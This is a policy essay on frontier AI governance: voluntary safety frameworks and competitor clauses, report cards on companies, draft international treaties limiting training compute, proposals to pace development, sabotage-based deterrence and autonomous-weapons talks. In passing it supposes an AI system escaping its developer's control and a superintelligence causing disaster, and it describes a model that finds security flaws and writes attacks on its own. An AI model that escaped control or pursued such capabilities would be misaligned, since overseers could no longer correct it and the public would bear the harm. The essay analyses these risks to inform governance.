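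The argument that AI is too useful to stigmatise is convincing for AI in general and for AI research, where the dangerous ability is also the profitable one. It is weak for help with biological weapons, which most people already find repugnant and few companies want to sell. Hacking is in between, because people already condemn an attack on a hospital but many of them admire the model that could carry it out. A norm against publishing such a model would work only if people disapproved of the release before anyone had been hurt.

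## What AI companies do when a rival ignores a safety rule

Most safety rules for frontier AI are voluntary, as Z.ai's two-week delay was, and the leading developers have made some of their rules depend on what rivals do. Some have adopted competitor clauses, which let a company relax a safety rule if a rival proceeds without a comparable one.

### From Seoul to the EU code

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If they couldn't, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The pledge makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful.

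The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks, documents explaining how they would keep these promises, before a summit in France in February 2025. Four more companies signed later, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework by late 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) therefore counts eight companies that broke the promise to publish. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from France, the United States and South Korea. Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026)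 found that Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework last summer.

The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it is backed by a binding law, the AI Act. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse have to show this in some other way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. According to TechInformed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest "overreach". None of the main Chinese developers is on the list.

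### Three ways to make a rule depend on rivals

A typical framework names some dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and specifies what the company must do when a model crosses one. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a "High" threshold for biology, which a model crosses if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has worked out what they should be.

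The best-known competitor clause, in the same document, allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for a High or Critical capability if another developer builds or releases a system with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, remain "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. Critics objected to the clause immediately, according to Fortune (2025).

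OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without meeting these fairly demanding conditions. When its safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless rival could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, though it may shorten or redact what it publishes.

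Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also takes rivals into account in the company's ordinary decisions. When the company judges whether a model that people could misuse is safe enough to release, it considers the safeguards on other public models. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. Its protection against theft of a model's weights can also count as adequate if it matches what others do for similar models.

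In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

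| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival does | Builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Offers a similar public model with few safeguards | Comes close to a highly capable model without a strong safety case |
| What the company may then do | Lower its safeguards for that capability | Judge that its own release adds little risk | Proceed without breaking a promise to delay |
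| Minimum it must keep | More protection than the rival | An "acceptable" level of risk | Its own company plan |
| What it must disclose | The change, and evidence that it is still more careful | Nothing specific to this decision | Regular risk reports, but no separate notice |

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's differ most when nobody knows how careful a rival is. OpenAI's rule stays in force until the company confirms that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, while Anthropic promises to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Since companies rarely let competitors inspect their unreleased models, Anthropic's promise may seldom apply. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

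### How one holdout can release the others

Suppose company H, which has weak safeguards, is close to building a model that can automate AI research. Anthropic is no longer clearly ahead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither of its promises to delay applies. OpenAI investigates, then announces that it is lowering its own requirements for this capability, but stays slightly more careful than H. Google DeepMind then compares its protection against theft with that of similar models, which now include OpenAI's as well as H's. Each company has followed its own policy, yet a single holdout has weakened the limits on the others, even though they might all have preferred to keep the stricter rules.

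OpenAI's condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because each company assesses only its own contribution. Suppose H's model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and each of five other companies would add an independent 2% chance by relaxing its rules. The first company to do so raises the total risk from 20% to 21.6%, which it might not consider a meaningful increase. Once all five have done so, the total is about 28%.

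The argument for competitor clauses is much stronger when the danger is misuse. If a rival has published the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons, attackers can use that model, so strict safeguards on an equally capable one will stop very few attacks. But if the danger is that a company's own system escapes its control, a rival's carelessness doesn't make that system any safer. Google DeepMind's policy partly reflects this distinction. It mentions rivals' safeguards when discussing the release of models that people could misuse, but not the release of models that automate AI research.

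Anthropic reasonably argues in its defence that if a careful developer stops alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a technology race, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is clearly ahead follows the same logic. The promise's weakness is that the company itself decides whether it is ahead and whether its rivals are careful, and it profits from finding that it needn't wait.

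*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the change as abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. Reviewers convened by the Future of Life Institute criticise the whole industry, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had cited competitors as the reason. A company is more likely to keep a conditional promise, partly because it requires less. As Downs and colleagues argued about treaties, high compliance with an easy rule is little evidence that the rule changes behaviour.

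Conditional promises can also improve safety. If all the leading companies can show that they are careful, Anthropic has to match them or wait. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more costly. So an outside audit that reliably showed which companies were careful might strengthen these policies more than stricter wording would.

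### Scoring companies against their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The forum publishes guidance on keeping such commitments, which may have helped its members. But companies that already take safety seriously may also be more likely to join, and the same selection effect complicates studies of treaties.

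*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so demanding standards don't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing.

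The *AI Safety Index* is broader. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 2026.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | EU code | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Grade from Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | Signed | 20% | C |
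| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | 21% | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Not signed | None | D- |
| Alibaba | No | No | Not signed | None | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter only | 16% | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Not signed | None | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Signed | None | F |

Whether a company signed the commitments does not reliably predict its grade. Mistral came last despite signing both the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Alibaba, which signed neither, scored higher than Mistral and xAI.

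These grades have serious limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed what the frameworks promise, not whether companies keep the promises or whether the safeguards work. They graded Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite, and their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The *AI Safety Index* does consider conduct, but its reviewers relied mostly on public information and could weigh the indicators as they liked. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call for a ban on superintelligence.

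### When a rule changed a release

A published policy matters only if it changes what a company does, and in a few cases it has. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The protections included classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers) and tighter security for the model's weights. About eight weeks later OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and added its own safeguards.

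That same July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although xAI had promised in its framework to share such results. An earlier draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final version, published in August, no longer included them. A draft isn't a commitment, but a company would act this way if its safety promises didn't constrain it.

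In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 the same week, and OpenAI released its model about three weeks later. Moonshot had presumably already planned its release, so the timing is weak evidence of how rivals react to restraint.

The most important case is Anthropic's model Mythos, which in the first half of 2026 found thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and later released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public. But by August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at hacking, and Z.ai then published its weights. Anthropic's restraint therefore seems to have given defenders a head start of some months,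 but it didn't keep the capability scarce.

With Fable 5, too, it can be hard to tell whether a restriction resulted from the company's own rule. Within days of the model's release in June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Because the government imposed these restrictions, no company could have avoided them by arguing that a rival was careless.

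No company is known to have cancelled a finished frontier model because of its own safety framework. The confirmed cases of restraint are mostly added safeguards, limited access and short delays. A company might abandon a dangerous project early without telling anyone, so the public record may miss some cases.

### Leaving viral data out of biological models

Some AI models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect an organism or to design new proteins. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale removed viral and toxin sequences from the training data for the open version of its protein model ESM3. In 2025 the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for its open-weight model Evo 2. Other developers train on general databases that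 include viruses, or use viral data deliberately, for example to predict which variants of a coronavirus will spread.

Excluding these viruses makes Evo 2 perform poorly on them, and the model is of little use to someone designing a vaccine against one. But most users don't need that ability, so developers can keep a narrow restriction like this even if others don't.

It is less clear how much safety leaving this data out provides. Researchers who tested Evo 2 in 2025 found that outsiders could restore part of the missing ability at far less expense than building the model. Much of the excluded data is also public. But making a working virus takes much more than better computer predictions, and nobody has shown that the restored ability would be enough to help an attacker. The omission probably deters casual misuse more than it hinders a skilled group. If even one developer published an equally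 good model trained on the missing data, most of the benefit would be lost.

### Cheap talk or the first draft of a law

On one view, signing a voluntary rule shows little commitment, because companies get credit for signing and lose little if they later change their minds. Considerable evidence supports this view. Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories broke the simple promise to publish a framework, four leading companies weakened their pledges to pause, and xAI released Grok 4 without the report it had promised. Companies can also change their policies quietly. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, notes that the April 2026 revision was the company's first without a press release. It describes the revision as an improvement overall, but one that still relies on the company's own judgement.

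However, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The *AI Safety Index* reviewers still criticised Anthropic's other military work. They also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. The norm against military use seems to be breaking down, although the companies may simply have wanted the contracts.

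On the other view, voluntary rules become the baseline for law. According to GovAI, the frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. OpenAI has published a separate document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European rules.

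Making safety promises required little of companies, and many took them lightly, but the promises gave lawmakers a text to start from and evidence that the requirements were feasible. California's approach is flawed because it fines a company for breaking its own framework, which makes a vague promise safer for the company than a precise one. A developer that lowers its safeguards under a competitor clause may not have violated its framework if it met the clause's conditions. The EU's AI Act is less vulnerable to this problem because companies can't rewrite it. Meta has to comply with the Act even though it rejected the EU's code of practice.

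## Agreements among states that leave some AI developers outside

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover a developer that never offers its models in Europe, and no national law covers every developer either. Some researchers and company leaders therefore want governments to agree on limits, or at least to slow down the companies they control. Any such plan has to deal with developers that keep working outside it.

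### A treaty that denies chips to outsiders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty with commentary. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first two members of its Executive Council, where either could veto any decision, but the treaty is meant to have worldwide membership. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

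The limits apply to the amount of computation used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

| Training computation | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
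| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of those models are open-weight, so the draft restricts only how much further anyone may train them.

Members would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) and move it to a site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster isn't much use for a prohibited training run. However, better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If that continued for four years, the same 16 chips could match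 the two-year run in nine days. The draft therefore also bans research that advances general AI. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

Only members could own or operate the chips and factories that might lead to superintelligence. A government that joined could keep using existing AI and supervised computing, while one that refused would get neither chips nor the equipment to make them. This would give holdouts a reason to join, like the trade rules in the chemical weapons ban and unlike current American chip controls.

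If an outsider carried on anyway, the members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, and every member would have to take reasonable measures to support these efforts, or at least not obstruct them. They wouldn't need to prove what the outsider intended, because the draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The draft treats holdouts more harshly than any of the four weapons bans does.

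The draft agreement would do less to restrain the United States and China, which would lead it. The Executive Council acts only by consensus, so it could do nothing if either broke the rules. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to catch the other, and on its own power to respond. Taiwan is another difficulty, since it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would object to its membership. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one for Taiwan's nuclear plants, which international inspectors visit even though Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

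Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet want to sign such a treaty, and they propose to build up to it in stages, beginning with transparency measures. But a fixed limit allows more capable models as time passes. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues assume, 10²⁴ operations would achieve today roughly what 3 × 10²⁴ achieved when they published the draft in November 2025, so the strict limit would now allow a model about as capable as DeepSeek V3 unless the members lowered it.

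### Leaving when an outsider catches up

The draft treaty would have its members stop a dangerous outsider. In the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers what members should do if they can't. The paper assumes that China and the NATO countries have capped training computation, while some less capable states remain outside the agreement. It also assumes that members can't switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

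Finke reviewed earlier treaties, including those on nuclear arms, biological weapons and the ozone layer, and found that none lists conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. For AI, Finke recommends a cap for a fixed period, after which an organisation created at the start would specify when development could safely resume. A fixed expiry date alone would be simpler, but developers who expected the cap to end could use the time to prepare for a race.

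Members could also withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances. Finke imagines that an outsider far behind the members acquires enough chips for a training run at their limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which would let members resume in time to stay ahead.

This would reassure a government afraid of being trapped in the treaty, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's competitor clause. One outsider with a construction site could release every member from the cap, even if the outsider was well behind in everything except chips. The members would then race one another as well as the outsider, and they would be much closer to dangerous capabilities than the outsider. A safer clause might let members raise the cap only as far as they needed to stay ahead.

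Without an exit clause, a member that wanted to leave would have to rely on the exception for unforeseen changes in the general law of treaties. Finke thinks the exception might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful for the same reason as in Ukraine's case, since anyone negotiating such a treaty would have thought about outsiders.

### Slowing down without a treaty

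Other proposals would require much less. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could agree to that without first deciding how to treat holdouts.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. After creating a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

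As an American law, this would not bind Chinese developers, so the effect of a wait depends on how far ahead American developers are. Finke puts their lead at about seven months, which matches Epoch AI's average. If a 90-day wait stopped all progress, two waits would erase about six months of that lead. In practice the loss would be smaller, because staff could continue their research with older models. Amodei's plan therefore seems workable if stronger models arrive once or twice a year, but it would be harder to sustain if they arrived every few months, when the danger would presumably be greatest.

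Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The suspicion has some basis. Large companies can afford mandatory assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, in September. Leading companies may all want a rule because it protects them from newcomers.

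One reply is that the wait would fall mainly on companies, including Anthropic, that already have much stronger models than anyone else. A company trying to entrench itself would be unlikely to choose a rule that gives its rivals two or three months to catch up. Another reply is that thousands of ordinary safety rules are easier for large firms to afford, and this doesn't make the rules unnecessary. Both replies are fair, but they are better arguments for the wait than for the paperwork. Legislators could reduce the problem by exempting companies far from the frontier and by having the government set the tests instead of the companies.

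Even if the charge is wrong, it could do damage, because a developer that sees a norm as a competitor's trick is less likely to accept it. Amodei has also argued for strict controls on selling chips to Chinese companies, which gives them more reason for suspicion than American companies have.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an approach that doesn't require states to join an agreement. They argue that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, for example by corrupting a training run, and then by attacking data centres if that fails, and that no state would try if it knew this. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

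A state can't escape a threat of attack by refusing to sign, as it can with a treaty. The threat of air strikes worked on Syria in 2013, before it joined the chemical weapons ban, but Syria was weak. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so each country might doubt that the other would carry out its threat.

Sabotage also requires a state to know when a rival is getting too close. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a dangerous AI project may look like any other large training run, and some gains don't require a large run, as Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 showed. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, but acting sooner risks bombing a company whose project isn't dangerous. Enforcing the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues may lead to similar attacks, but the agreement would first give everyone the same numerical limits,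 inspections and a way to settle disputes. These would make mistaken attacks less likely and justified ones easier to defend to other governments.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments' most developed attempt to limit a military use of AI concerns autonomous weapons. Most governments say they want limits. In the General Assembly's 2024 vote on the subject, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). Fifteen states abstained, including China, India, Israel, Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. The last four have since left the landmine ban. States that fear an invasion seem wary of giving up autonomous weapons or landmines.

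The Assembly adopted another resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Such resolutions are not binding, but the great powers still do not always support them. The United States and Russia opposed two others on military AI that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. One of these, on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, passed in committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

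States discussed binding rules on autonomous weapons at a review conference of the convention on conventional weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a new protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. But the convention has 128 parties, and any of them can block a decision.

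Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates spent the week in informal session. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how delegates weakened the proposal. On Friday the text still provided for a protocol. Overnight its supporters gave up the protocol to win over the United States and Russia, and by about 2 a.m. they were offering to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the delegates had replaced the first with "elaborate" and deleted the second.

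A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", and the UN's head of disarmament described it as a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The pessimistic view seems closer to the truth, because Russia and the United States can each still veto the experts' text.

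Landmine campaigners faced the same obstacle under the same convention in 1996, and got their treaty by negotiating outside it. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says the most committed states are increasingly prepared to do the same if the talks stay blocked. Their treaty would almost certainly start without the United States and Russia, and possibly without China, India and Israel.

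A treaty on autonomous weapons that the great powers did not join would test whether a norm can limit a military use of AI without them. Like the landmine treaty, it might make it awkward for American forces to use the weapons alongside European forces, or discourage companies from supplying them. The United States might also begin to defend its weapons in the treaty's terms, for instance by promising that a human approves each attack.

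Conditions are less favourable for a ban on autonomous weapons than they were for the ban on landmines. Breaches would be harder to identify, as Crootof warned, and the weapons are more valuable. Deen quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that drones have caused most of this year's casualties in Ukraine. People still control most of these drones, but jamming gives both armies a reason to use drones that strike independently. Activists told ABC News that armies have used such drones in only a few cases, so a ban could still be adopted before most armies depend on them.

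The harm from autonomous weapons is mostly the sum of the harm each army does with them, so a treaty could do some good even if several large armies ignored it. Such a treaty's success would therefore be only weak evidence that a partial agreement could prevent a disaster that one AI developer can cause alone.

### How much time an agreement would buy

How long an agreement delays a dangerous AI capability depends mostly on which developers stay outside it. Suppose the leading developer is 12 months away from the capability, and every member of the agreement, including the leader, stops today. At its present pace, an outsider g months behind the leader needs g months to catch up and another 12 to reach the capability, so it gets there g months later than the leader would have.

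Members might slow the outsider down by denying it chips. We assume this would halve its pace throughout, based on Moonshot's forecast of how losing all foreign computing power would affect its own progress. The outsider would also lose the members' new ideas and could no longer train on answers from their newer models. It could still copy what they had already released, so we assume this would halve its pace only once it had caught up. Nobody has a good estimate of the second effect, and half is just a guess.

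The delay in months is g/a + 12/b − 12, where a is the outsider's pace while catching up and b is its pace afterwards, both as a share of the present pace. With both measures, a is ½ and b is ¼.

| Who carries on | Present pace | Loses members' new ideas | Loses chips | Loses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | As long as the pause lasts | The same | The same | The same |
| The leader | 0 months | 12 months | 12 months | 36 months |
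| A follower 6 months behind | 6 months | 18 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| A follower 18 months behind | 18 months | 30 months | 48 months | 72 months |

The follower six months behind roughly represents the best Chinese developers. The one 18 months behind could be the next developer outside the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that developer to be a couple of years behind, so 18 months is slightly more pessimistic. For the leader, only the figure of zero is realistic. A leader has little to learn from developers behind it, and today's leaders are American companies, which could lose their chips only if their own government or its closest partners turned against them.

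Chip denial and lost ideas matter more than the original gap, together extending a six-month delay to four years. The added delay depends on members stopping early, because it comes from slowing work that the outsider still has to do. If members waited until the capability was one month away, denying chips to the follower six months behind would delay it by 13 months instead of 24.

The outsider could also speed up. If it were not denied chips and lost no ideas, the follower six months behind would cancel the whole delay by working one and a half times as fast, while the one 18 months behind would need to work two and a half times as fast. A government that had treated AI as a commercial matter might manage the smaller speedup by pooling its companies' chips and staff, but the larger one would be much harder, particularly for a country that couldn't buy more chips.

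### Whether one outsider defeats the agreement

Scher and colleagues accept the main objection to a partial agreement, that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. They point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as a success even though four states built nuclear weapons outside it. A superintelligence treaty with the same record would be a failure. A partial agreement might even make things worse by holding back careful developers until a careless one overtakes them.

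The best reply is that a later disaster is less likely if people use the time well, and that fewer developers means fewer chances of one. The strength of this reply depends on the numbers. Suppose that without an agreement, the leader builds the first superintelligence, with a 30% chance of disaster. With an agreement, an outsider that takes fewer precautions builds it later. The outsider's chance of disaster would be 45% today, and each year of safety research by others cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. After a two-year delay the risk is about 36%, still higher than without an agreement. After four years it is just under 30%, and after six it is 24%. In the table, the follower six months behind takes four years only if it loses both chips and ideas.

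That calculation counts only the first superintelligence. Without an agreement, both the leader and the outsider eventually build one. If later ones are dangerous as well and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 62%. An agreement that stopped only the leader would lower this to 45%, even without a delay.

The value of an agreement that leaves some developers outside depends largely on whether the owner of the first superintelligence could stop everyone else from building another. If so, who built it first would be crucial, and a short delay would not be worth letting a careless outsider win. If not, every developer who stays out of the race reduces the risk, as it does whenever several actors could each cause a disaster.

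The value of delay also depends on what researchers can do with it. Scher and colleagues think that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe. A long pause helps a lot if researchers can make progress by studying existing models, but it withholds what they need if they have to study more capable ones. The outsider would also have to adopt their findings, and it may not want to if doing so would slow it down.

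Of the assumptions behind such an agreement, governments can do most about the assumption that a dangerous system requires many advanced chips. As long as it requires thousands, outsiders will probably be few, slow and visible enough for a coalition to pressure. If better algorithms reduce that number to a few dozen, almost any government or well-funded group could build a dangerous system outside the agreement. An agreement that included the United States and China could postpone this by restricting research as well as chips, but an American pause alone would leave Chinese researchers free to keep improving the algorithms.
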